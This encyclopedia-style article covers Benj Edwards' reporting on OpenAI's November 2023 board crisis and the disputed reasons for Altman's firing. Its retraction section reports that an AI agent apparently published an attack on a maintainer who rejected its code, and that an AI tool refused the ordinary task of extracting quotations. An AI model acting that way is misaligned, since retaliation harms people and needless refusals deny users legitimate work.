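# Benj Edwards' coverage of the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

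## The five days at OpenAI and Edwards' reporting on them

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023 its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Most of the staff then threatened to quit, the board appointed two interim chief executives in three days, and Microsoft, a major investor, offered Altman a job. By Wednesday 22 November he had a deal to return under a new board.

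Benj Edwards covered the crisis for Ars Technica, a technology news site owned by the publisher Condé Nast, where he wrote about artificial intelligence and the history of technology. Bloggers quoted and recommended his articles as the crisis unfolded. The evidence for what he wrote comes from other writers who quoted or discussed the articles, not from the articles themselves.

### A charity in control of a company

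OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system able to do any intellectual task a person can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019, to raise capital, it set up a "capped-profit" subsidiary, which could pay investors a return only up to a limit. The board of the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., kept control of the subsidiary and could dismiss the chief executive.

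In its announcement of Altman's departure, OpenAI (2023) described the charity as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" and added that the independent directors held no equity. Investors had little say. Even Microsoft, which had announced a $10 billion investment in January 2023, was only a minority owner. In the Fortune article *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal*, Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023) explained that the directors' job was to create safe and broadly beneficial AGI, regardless of the effect on shareholders. They also noted that Altman, unusually for a founder, owned no stake in OpenAI, so he lacked the control that Mark Zuckerberg has over Meta.

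Entrepreneur India's *We Learnt About ChatGPT Launch on X* lists the six people who sat on OpenAI's board in November 2023. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. Brockman was its president and chaired the board, and Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three members were independent. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group.

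The board shrank from nine members to six earlier in 2023, when Will Hurd, a former Texas congressman; Shivon Zilis, a director at the brain-implant company Neuralink; and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, stepped down. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove a colleague without notice or a formal meeting. Sutskever and the three independent directors had enough votes to do so on the smaller board, but would have been one vote short on a board of nine.

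### 17 to 22 November 2023

The four directors voted on Thursday 16 November, the day before the public announcement, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a later summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Altman learned of the decision on Friday. Lichtenberg and Ivanova relay Brockman's account that Sutskever asked Altman to join a video meeting at noon, where the board told him he was fired. Brockman was not in the meeting.

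The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive while a formal search began. It also removed Brockman as chair but kept him as an employee reporting to the new chief executive. Within hours, Brockman decided to leave. Giles (2023), in *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out*, reported his departure that evening and quoted his post about his pride in what the group had built "since starting in my apartment 8 years ago". Three senior researchers also resigned that Friday: Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating AI risk; and Szymon Sidor.

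By Saturday 18 November, reporters were describing talks to undo the firing. Michael Tsai (2023) collected excerpts from much of this coverage in *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI*, a blog post that he kept updating for days. A source close to Altman told Alex Heath and Nilay Patel of The Verge that the board had agreed in principle to resign and let Altman and Brockman return, but had then missed a 5 pm deadline. The source had an obvious interest in that version. Bloomberg's reporters, citing people familiar with the negotiations, wrote that the talks were stuck on the makeup and role of the board.

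On Sunday 19 November, the board ended that round of talks by naming Emmett Shear, a co-founder and former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. He replaced Murati, who had publicly sided with Altman. Shear had said he wanted AI development to slow down a great deal. In a remark that the blogger John Gruber quoted, he put the current speed at 10 and recommended "a 1-2 instead".

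Altman chose to join Microsoft that same Sunday evening. Slashdot's *Sam Altman To Return as OpenAI CEO* (2023) quotes his later statement that "it was clear that was the best path for me and the team". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new advanced AI research team there. As Gruber noted at the time, Nadella admitted on CNBC that neither had officially signed on as an employee, and he laughed when asked who would be running OpenAI the next day. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A tale of two camps* overstates the move when it says the two men had "already landed" at Microsoft by the start of the week.

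On Monday 20 November, most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. That afternoon, Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, a newsletter article whose author had interviewed Altman two days before the firing, predicted further twists. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced "an agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive. It was already Wednesday on the American east coast, so accounts differ on the date. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists puts the reinstatement on Tuesday, while the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2023) filed OpenAI's statement under 22 November.

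The new board initially had three members: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left, and neither Altman nor Brockman got a seat back. Nadella called the change a "first essential step" towards more stable governance.

### What Edwards wrote

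Edwards' best-known piece on the crisis is an overview from Saturday 18 November, the day after the firing. In *Details emerge of surprise board coup that ousted CEO Sam Altman*, a short post that takes its title from Edwards' headline, Willison called the overview "the best condensed summary I've seen yet" of what people knew. Willison is an experienced observer of the field, so his praise is good evidence that Edwards had gathered the known facts quickly and well. It is weaker evidence that the overview's explanations were right, since Willison had no more access to the boardroom that day than other readers did.

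Tsai quotes two paragraphs under Edwards' name, almost certainly from the same overview. In the first, Edwards wrote that "reports emerged" on Friday night that Sutskever had "likely orchestrated" the removal over the safety and speed of OpenAI's releases. He was careful to attribute the claim to others and to present it as probable. In the second, he quoted Sutskever defending the removal to an emergency staff meeting as "the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit". Edwards credited the quotation to The Information, a subscription news site that had a transcript of the meeting.

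*What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?*, a post on the technology discussion site Slashdot, matches that quotation from The Information but includes more of what Sutskever said. Asked whether the firing amounted to a coup, he first allowed that "You can call it this way", then disagreed with the word. When someone asked whether backroom removals were a good way to govern such a company, he conceded that there was "not an ideal element to it". Tsai quotes only the confident part. He may have made the cut himself, but anyone who read only that version would have thought Sutskever more certain than he was at the meeting.

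The same Slashdot post quotes several paragraphs of an Ars Technica overview without naming its writer. The overview is probably Edwards', since the date and subject fit his piece, but other Ars reporters also covered the crisis. The quoted paragraphs rely on the technology journalist Kara Swisher, whose sources told her that OpenAI's developer conference on 6 November had been an "inflection moment" at which Altman pushed "too far, too fast". They also mention rumours of an internal research breakthrough, a few days before press reports linked the firing to a project called Q*. One sentence says that, according to "insiders", the firing was mostly a power play arising from a rift between Altman and Sutskever. In Slashdot's version that sentence names no outlet, so it is unclear whether Ars had spoken to the insiders or was repeating someone else's reporting. The Slashdot post is also not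 fully reliable, since it opens by saying that Microsoft's share price plunged 16% on the news, when the actual fall was under 3%.

Edwards published at least two more articles that week. The headline of one, also dated 18 November, compared the talks with Altman to the board pressing "Ctrl-Z", the keyboard shortcut for undo. A later history of the crisis cites the article for the claim that Altman was ambivalent about returning and would want significant changes, and attributes that claim to The Verge. The other article was about the employee letter. Birchtree's *OpenAI's chaotic weekend*, by the blogger Matt Birchler, quotes a sentence from it, credited to Edwards, and then notes that the number of signatures had already gone up.

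In the surviving passages, Edwards mainly summarises other people's reporting, and he is mostly scrupulous about crediting it. Such articles record what was public by a given hour, which outlet made each claim, and how firmly. Where the source material was public, as with the board's announcement or Brockman's posts, readers could compare his account with the original. They could not tell from his articles whether Swisher's or The Information's unnamed sources were telling the truth, or whether two outlets making the same claim had different sources or the same one.

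Repetition can also make a claim look better supported than it is. For example, Jon Victor and Amir Efrati of The Information reported the three researchers' resignations, citing unnamed people who said the three had told associates they were leaving. Ars Technica included the news in its coverage, and by Saturday afternoon Lichtenberg and Ivanova had reported in Fortune that three senior scientists had resigned, citing Ars Technica. The news was correct, but a reader who saw it in all three places might have counted three confirmations when there may have been only one set of sources. Claims about motive call for even more caution, because their sources had reason to favor one side.

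### The 2026 retraction

Ars Technica dismissed Edwards in early 2026 after retracting an article that contained invented quotations. Dupré first reported the dismissal for Futurism in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. Ars declined to comment on personnel decisions, but by 28 February his biography on the site was in the past tense.

The article was about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Shambaugh had rejected a code contribution from what he identified as an AI agent, and the agent then apparently published an attack on him. Edwards and a colleague, Kyle Orland, wrote the story on 13 February. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, which broke the news of the retraction, reproduces one of the sentences that the article attributed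 to Shambaugh's blog but that does not appear there. According to a retraction notice quoted in MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* (2026), the story was online from 2:40 pm to 4:22 pm on 13 February. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) dates the removal to 15 February, apparently a confusion with the editor's note published that day.

Edwards took full responsibility and said that Orland had no part in the error. By his account, he was ill in bed with a fever and tried to extract verbatim quotations from Shambaugh's post with an experimental AI tool built on Anthropic's Claude Code. The tool refused on content policy grounds because the post described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, and used it as a quotation without checking it against the original. He maintained that he and Orland had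 written the article's text themselves.

Ken Fisher, the editor-in-chief, called the episode a "serious failure of our standards" and apologised to Shambaugh. He also wrote, "We have reviewed recent work and have not identified additional issues." The retracted story was unrelated to OpenAI's board and gives no reason to infer errors in Edwards' 2023 articles on the crisis. Fisher's review is not evidence that those articles are accurate either, since a check of "recent work" in February 2026 probably did not go back more than two years.

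## Why Altman was fired: candour, safety and Q*

By the time Altman returned, three explanations for his firing were circulating. The directors said he had not been candid with them. News reports cited a dispute over safety and, at the end of the week, a research project called Q*. Former directors and executives have since described the events in interviews and under oath. Their accounts mostly support the directors' explanation, but several of the incidents they describe concern safety reviews.

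### The candour statement

OpenAI's announcement of 17 November explained the firing in two sentences. It said that after "a deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman's lack of candour was hindering its "ability to exercise its responsibilities", and that it no longer had confidence in him. The directors gave no example of anything he had misrepresented or withheld. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes a second statement from that Sunday, in which they blamed his "behavior and lack of transparency", again without giving examples.

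Staff wanted a fuller explanation. Tsai quotes a report by Kali Hays that Sutskever passed on two explanations from the board. Altman had supposedly given two people the same project and had told two directors different things about an employee. One of Hays' sources said neither explanation made sense to the staff. On their own, they look like weak grounds for firing the head of a company that was about to sell shares at a valuation above $80 billion. The incidents would matter more if they were typical of Altman, but the board had not argued that they were.

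On The TED AI Show podcast in May 2024, Toner accused Altman of years of withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and sometimes "outright lying to the board" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Each time, she said, he had an innocent-sounding explanation, until the four directors who fired him "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

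Her best-known example is that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. The example is weaker than it sounds because Altman may not have expected the launch to matter much. OpenAI staff had regarded ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview", and outside developers had had access to the underlying model since March 2022. Still, the board did object at the time. Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified in 2026 that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She works for his company Neuralink and has four children with him.

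Toner's other examples are harder to explain away. One concerns the OpenAI Startup Fund, which carried the company's name but belonged to Altman. Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* summarises the account in Keach Hagey's 2025 book, in which a director learned by chance in the summer of 2023 that the fund was not paying out to the investors who should have benefited. The board took months to find out who owned it. Altman said the arrangement was temporary and for tax reasons.

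Another example concerns Toner's own seat. In October 2023 she co-published a paper that described the safety approach of Anthropic, a rival company, more favourably than OpenAI's. She said Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board, when they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him. *OpenAI #12*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), repeats Hagey's more specific account, in which Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should go, though McCauley had not said so. Mowshowitz considers this sufficient reason to fire Altman, whatever else he did. Mowshowitz had defended the board's decision since 2023, so he was inclined to accept Hagey's account, but his argument is a good one. Removing Toner would have left independent directors with two of five seats instead of three of six, unless a new one replaced her. If Hagey is right, Altman was using a false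 statement to change the membership of the board that supervised him.

Much of the evidence came from Sutskever and Murati. According to Al-Sibai's summary, Sutskever telephoned Toner and suggested that she talk to Murati, who described Altman's management as toxic. Murati said that Altman had brought a human resources representative to their one-to-one meetings for weeks, until she promised not to share certain information with the board. She and Sutskever later sent large files of evidence to sympathetic directors in self-deleting emails.

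In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described Sutskever's roughly 70-page dossier in The New Yorker. Mowshowitz quotes their assessment at length in *OpenAI #16*, including the admission that the documents contain no "smoking gun". The documents record many alleged deceptions, each of which a reader might dismiss on its own. In one of them, Altman offers the same job to two people, which sounds much like the explanation that had baffled staff in November 2023. Sutskever had apparently given them only one or two items from a long list.

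At the trial of Musk's lawsuit the following month, lawyers referred to a 52-page memo by Sutskever. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, quotes the memo's central charge, that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying". The New Yorker's higher page count may include Sutskever's material on Brockman.

The accounts from Toner, Hagey, The New Yorker and the trial overlap heavily because the same few people supplied the documents and gave the interviews, so they are not four independent confirmations. Some support comes from outside that group. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked for Altman at OpenAI for two years, wrote during the crisis that Altman was always nice to him but had lied to him "on various occasions". Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, had written in private notes that "the problem with OpenAI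 is Sam himself". Amodei now runs a competitor, but he wrote the notes while he was at OpenAI, years before the firing.

Altman has not offered a detailed rebuttal. The New Yorker reported that when directors pressed him to acknowledge a pattern of deception in a call after the firing, he replied, "I can't change my personality." He told the magazine that he did not recall saying this. When asked in court whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered "I believe so", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). By then, former directors had testified that they removed him over his "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight".

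The closest thing to an official verdict on the firing is a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which a committee of the new board hired in December 2023. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the November announcement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales" and attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust. They also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

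The finding that the announcement accurately gave the directors' reasons concerns only what they believed, and the summary leaves open whether Altman had in fact misled them. According to the same summary, the directors acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, which does not fit well with the phrase "deliberative review process".

Outsiders cannot check the firm's reasoning because it produced no written report, according to the technology newsletter Tech Brew's account of the New Yorker investigation. Mowshowitz calls the inquiry "mostly fake" and argues that the new directors wanted to clear Altman of crimes and move on. This gives more reason to doubt the inquiry's judgement of Altman's conduct than its account of the old board's motives, since the lawyers interviewed former directors and their finding matches what Toner said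 afterwards.

### The safety explanation

Edwards had passed on reports that Sutskever "likely orchestrated" the firing over safety and speed. An important source was The Information, which reported on the Friday that the firing "followed internal arguments among employees" about whether the company was developing AI safely enough. That wording gives the order of events but not the cause. The Information's evidence about Sutskever's motive was also indirect. Some employees inferred from a question at the staff meeting that he might have thought Altman was commercialising the software too quickly.

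Sutskever's defence of the firing, which Edwards also quoted, does not settle why the board fired Altman. A director could say that the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission whether he thought Altman was moving recklessly fast or lying to the board. Edwards was more careful than other writers about the reason, and his "likely" has held up better than their certainty. In a passage that Tsai reproduces, David Goldman wrote that the overseers feared "the technological equivalent of a nuclear bomb" and that Altman's speed risked a global catastrophe, "So the board fired him."

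Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that Altman's firing was not a response to "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". He called it a "breakdown in communications". Axios obtained the memo and reported it that weekend, soon after the explanation it contradicted became public. When Shear took over, he also denied that the board had removed Altman over a disagreement about safety. After leaving the board, Toner wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2023) that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI’s work". WilmerHale later ruled out product safety and the pace of development as reasons.

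Lightcap, Shear and Toner each had a motive to play down safety as a reason for the firing. Lightcap needed to reassure employees and customers. Shear was trying to hold the company together, and he knew only what the directors had told him. Toner faced criticism from investors such as Vinod Khosla, who blamed the firing on the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", a movement whose members often worry about advanced AI. But their interests differed. Lightcap worked for Altman's return, Toner had voted to remove him, and Shear had publicly called for AI development to slow down. Their agreement is therefore fairly strong evidence that the directors did not fire Altman simply for moving too fast.

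Safety may still have been relevant. In the same 2024 interview, Toner said that Altman had several times given the board "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at the company, which made it "basically impossible" for directors to know how well those processes were working. ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup* reports the reply of Bret Taylor, the new chair, who cited WilmerHale's finding that concerns about product safety had not driven the decision. Taylor's reply did not address Toner's complaint that the directors had no reliable way to find out whether a product was dangerous. She had not claimed that they thought a particular product was.

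Hagey and The New Yorker describe two such incidents. In Hagey's account, Altman claimed that OpenAI's safety board, which reviewed new models before release, had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then the company's most advanced model. Toner checked and found that it had approved only one. In the other incident, Microsoft released an early version of the technology in a test in India without completing a required safety review. Altman briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it. McCauley heard about "the breach" from an employee who took her aside as she left the meeting.

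Some people on the board's side linked Altman's honesty to AI safety themselves. Sutskever concluded that Altman's behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of how some directors interpreted the memos, which was that Altman's job "entrusted him with the future of humanity, but he could not be trusted". Murati texted Altman that the directors did not want his "hand on agi". She was reporting their views in the middle of a negotiation, but her text is consistent with the other statements. These directors seem to have held Altman to a higher standard of honesty because of what they thought he was building.

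The other half of Edwards' sentence, about Sutskever's role, holds up fairly well. Sutskever testified that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote. He compiled the dossier and brought Murati's evidence to the other directors. "Orchestrated" may still overstate his control. Toner testified that Sutskever's and Murati's concerns had materially advanced worries the board already had, and Al-Sibai relays Hagey's account that the other directors feared Sutskever might be a spy sent to test their loyalty.

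Sutskever's motives were probably mixed as well, and a summary that mentions only safety and speed leaves out his rivalry with Jakub Pachocki. Hagey reports that Altman had promised both men that they could direct the company's research, which led to months of lost work, and that Sutskever then began looking to replace Altman.

### A false assurance about safety review

Murati's testimony contains the clearest case where candour and safety are hard to separate. On 6 May 2026 the court in Oakland, California, watched a recording of her deposition in Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

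According to Peters, Murati found out when she asked Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review. Hagey tells what appears to be the same story and identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which Altman announced at the developer conference eleven days before the firing.

The review was meant to check a model before its public release. According to Altman, the lawyers had already decided that this model didn't need one, and until Murati spoke to Kwon she had only Altman's word for it. Had she believed him, the model could have been released unreviewed without anyone openly arguing that speed mattered more than safety. Mowshowitz thinks that skipping the review was "not crazy" for this model and that the offence was misreporting what the lawyer had said. A director who agreed with him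 on both points could vote to fire Altman and truthfully tell WilmerHale that product safety was not the reason.

Altman made the statement to Murati, so it is not itself an example of the poor candour "with the board" that the announcement alleged. The claim about the three GPT-4 enhancements fits that charge better. Murati called the mismatch between Altman's and Kwon's accounts a "misalignment". Kwon may have told Altman something different, or Altman may have misunderstood him.

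Murati described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related", not as a dispute about AI risk. She also testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab, which gives her some reason to criticise him. But she gave this evidence under oath, and her criticism is hard to reconcile with her support for his return, so her account deserves more weight than a similar one from an anonymous source.

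### Q*

The last explanation for the firing emerged on 22 November, as Altman was returning to OpenAI. Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had sent the board a letter before the firing, warning of a powerful discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that the letter and an AI algorithm were key developments before Altman's removal. Press reports linked the discovery to Q*, a project on logical and mathematical reasoning.

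Q* could reportedly solve mathematics problems at the level of grade-school pupils. Chatbots in 2023 wrote fluently but often failed at problems that required several exact steps, where one mistake makes the answer wrong. Any alarm about Q* would have been over the possibility that a system able to solve such problems reliably might, with more computing power, learn to solve much harder ones.

The project's existence is the best-supported part of the story. In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI was continuing the work under the name Strawberry. That September the company released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering and is much better at mathematics and programming than its predecessors. It is unclear how much of the original Q* survives in o1, but OpenAI turned this line of research into a product within a year.

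It is still unclear whether the board received a letter. A person familiar with the matter told Alex Heath of The Verge that the directors had not received one and that research progress had played no part in the firing. The writer Nick Heer, whom Tsai quotes, pointed out that The Verge had one source and Reuters had two. That difference does little to settle the question, because one person with access to the directors' correspondence would know more than two employees who had heard about a letter from colleagues, and neither outlet identified its sources closely enough for readers to judge. Both reports could be partly right if researchers wrote a letter that never reached the board.

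The claim that Q* caused the firing has held up least well. A letter sent before the vote did not necessarily influence it. Toner says the directors were already considering Altman's dismissal in October, and she has disputed that a technological advance frightened them. WilmerHale's finding on the pace of development also counts against the claim. Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey's account lists about ten points, including the startup fund and the India test, but no research breakthrough. Toner also seems to have little reason to conceal a safety warning that would have made the board's decision easier to defend, since she has publicly accused Altman of lying about safety processes.

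Other writers' quotations from Edwards do not show how he covered Q*. The Ars Technica overview, which is probably by Edwards, mentioned rumours of a breakthrough, but it was published four days before Reuters reported the letter.

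## The employee letter and the limits of the board's power

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to fire Altman, and WilmerHale later found that they had acted within their discretion. Even so, they had to agree to his return within five days.

### The letter of 20 November

Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces the letter in full. Most of it concerns the directors' conduct rather than Altman's, and the signatories did not argue that he had been honest with the board. They wrote that the way the board had fired Altman and removed Brockman as a director had "undermined our mission and company". They accused the directors of not providing written evidence for their allegations, negotiating in bad faith, and replacing Murati as interim chief executive against the company's interests.

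The employees' most damaging charge was that the directors had told executives that the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". The remark appears to be Toner's. Tsai quotes a Wall Street Journal account in which executives warned that the firing could bring the company down, and Toner replied, "That would actually be consistent with the mission." This was a defensible reading of the charity's purpose, because the directors owed their duty to humanity and OpenAI's survival came second, but it was a terrible thing to say to people whose cooperation the board needed.

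The signatories demanded that every director resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and that Altman and Brockman return. Otherwise they would go to Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone at OpenAI. They first wrote that they "may choose to resign", but two sentences later wrote that they "will take this step imminently" unless the board gives in.

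*Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a law review article by Fan and Nguyen (2025), lists Murati first among the signatories, followed by Lightcap and Kwon, so the company's top executives openly joined the revolt. Fan and Nguyen also write that the signatories rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to consider safety. That reads too much into the letter, which mentions safety only to praise the company's work on it.

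### How many people signed

Edwards reported the letter on the Monday. In the sentence that Birchtree quotes, he wrote that 650 of 770 employees, or 84%, had signed it and "will likely leave" if the board refused. His wording fairly reflects a letter that uses both "may" and "will".

Other reports from the same day give different figures because people were still signing. Neowin reported nearly 500 names. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* gave timed updates of more than 650 at 11:45 am, more than 700 at 2:11 pm and 737 just before 7 pm. Edwards' figure fits the late-morning count, and Birchler's correction to "over 700" fits the afternoon. A Financial Times report, republished by The Irish Times as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), gave 747 by the end of Monday. Later accounts usually give a total of 745,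 or 97%.

Reporters also disagreed about the size of the workforce. Fortune (2023) reported more than 500 signatures from 700 employees, and Fan and Nguyen reported nearly 670 from 700. Fan and Nguyen's figures give 96%, which is close to the final share only because they combine an unfinished count with a staff figure that was too low. With 770 employees, 670 signatures would be 87%.

### Sutskever's signature

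Sutskever signed a letter that demanded his own resignation. According to Maginative, he had told staff on Sunday night that Altman would not return as chief executive. On Monday morning he posted, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions", adding that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite it. The Irish Times reports that employees had been pressing him all weekend to change sides.

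Sutskever did not withdraw any of his allegations about Altman. He regretted what the firing was doing to the company, but he could still have believed his own dossier. The other three directors still had a majority without him. However, they had lost their only colleague who worked at OpenAI, and it would have been awkward to defend the firing with evidence compiled by a man who was now asking them to reverse it.

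### How the board lost

The bylaws let four directors dismiss a chief executive, but the directors could not stop employees from resigning or Microsoft from hiring them.

The board's first mistake was not explaining its reasons. The directors kept Sutskever's dossier to themselves, and by midweek an explanation would probably have come too late. One of Kali Hays' sources, whom Tsai quotes, said that any reason from the board now held "little to no sway" with staff.

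The employees had found a way to leave together. A researcher who resigns alone loses colleagues and access to computing power without stopping the company, but if nearly everyone leaves at once, they keep their colleagues and the company cannot operate. Birchler said at the time that OpenAI could not simply hire replacements because its staff were too specialised. As more people signed the letter, signing also became safer and refusing more conspicuous. Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not back Altman, so some of the 97% who signed may have had reservations.

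On Sunday Microsoft committed to hiring Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow, and on Tuesday its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, promised OpenAI's staff roles that matched their pay. The analyst Ben Thompson pointed out that Microsoft already had a perpetual licence to OpenAI's pre-AGI technology, including the source code and trained models. Microsoft lacked only the staff, and if they moved, the directors would control a company whose main assets Microsoft could use without the board's involvement.

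Few employees seem to have wanted to move to Microsoft. In December Business Insider called the threat "an audacious bluff", and one employee told its reporters that "No one wanted to go to Microsoft". The bluff was still strong, because the directors could not find out how many people would actually leave without letting it happen. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, argued that Microsoft had also been better off before the firing, when it had most of OpenAI's upside and was shielded from the risks. Nadella therefore had reason to prefer Altman's return to OpenAI, and he said publicly that he would back Altman at either company.

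The pending share sale would have let employees cash in some of their "profit participation units", which are claims on the company's future profits. The analysts Dylan Patel and Daniel Nishball estimated that key employees each held units worth more than $10 million, and assumed that the firing had ended the sale. Microsoft's promise to match compensation did not clearly cover that loss, so many employees would do best financially if Altman returned and the sale went ahead. The Information later reported that the sale would go ahead.

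The staff may have had reasons to sign besides protecting their payout. Pachocki, Madry and Sidor resigned on the Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone anything, and the letter's complaint about missing evidence was reasonable. Loyalty, anger and money were all reasons to sign, and we can't tell from the signatures which mattered most to each person.

On Monday night the remaining directors were still prepared to test whether employees would quit, according to The Irish Times. By then some investors were exploring legal action and OpenAI's customers were approaching rivals such as Anthropic and Cohere. A day later the board gave way in return for concessions that included Altman's agreement to an inquiry. He regained his board seat in March 2024, when the inquiry ended.

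Murati, who has since given the clearest insider's account of the stakes, testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", as Khaleej Times reports. She went further at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco in June 2026, saying that OpenAI would probably have disintegrated if she had not moved quickly, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report of Bloomberg's coverage. In practice, moving quickly meant working to bring Altman back. The threatened exodus makes her claim plausible, but she was also defending her own conduct, which had helped to create the danger, since hers was the first name on the letter. Toner was more critical, testifying that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew without realising that she was the wind, according to the same report.

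### What the failure means for AI governance

On the most sympathetic reading, the board did its duty but handled it badly. That Monday, Thompson wrote that the board was "in fact doing its job", because its charter did not require it to make money. Toner and McCauley still defended the decision six months later. The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) quotes them as saying the board's duty was to "provide independent oversight and protect the company's public-interest mission".

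The best reply is that the board's duty included handling the dismissal well. Directors who dismiss a popular founder for dishonesty should expect him to fight back and should decide beforehand what to tell the staff and the largest investor. This board had weeks to prepare, yet it had no explanation that its own interim chief executive would defend. Even with better preparation, the board might not have prevailed against Microsoft's offer and the share sale.

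Investors and many employees went further and called the board reckless. Their best evidence was Toner's remark about the company's destruction. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, responds in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that the directors restored Altman rather than let the company dissolve, which shows that they wanted to keep it. This is a good answer to the claim that they were indifferent to OpenAI's survival, but a weaker one to the charge of recklessness, because people can take foolish risks with something they value.

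A better version of the charge starts from the mission itself. Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023), in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*, note that the firing nearly moved Altman from a company with some checks on his ambitions to one that would have encouraged him to release models as fast as possible. Toner's remark would make sense if OpenAI's collapse would have slowed the development of dangerous technology. But Microsoft held a licence and had offered to hire the staff, so mostly the same people would probably have continued the same work without any charity having a say in it.

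Lostri and colleagues conclude more broadly that meaningful self-regulation through "clever corporate forms" is "a chimera". They argue that a company that wants both safety and sales will eventually put sales first, whatever its charter says. Three years later, Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and reached a similar conclusion. The three companies have similar public-spirited missions but different legal structures, and Lévesque finds that all of them resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest.

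One objection is that Lostri and colleagues, writing within days of the events, wrongly attributed the firing to excessive speed and accepted as fact that the board had received the Q* letter. Later evidence points to concerns about candour instead. Their explanation of why the board lost still holds, since Microsoft's offer and the share sale would have worked against the directors whatever their motive. A stronger objection is that the nonprofit structure did make a difference, because the directors fired a successful chief executive just before a lucrative share sale, which the board of an ordinary company would have been much less likely to do. However, the structure did little to help them enforce that decision.

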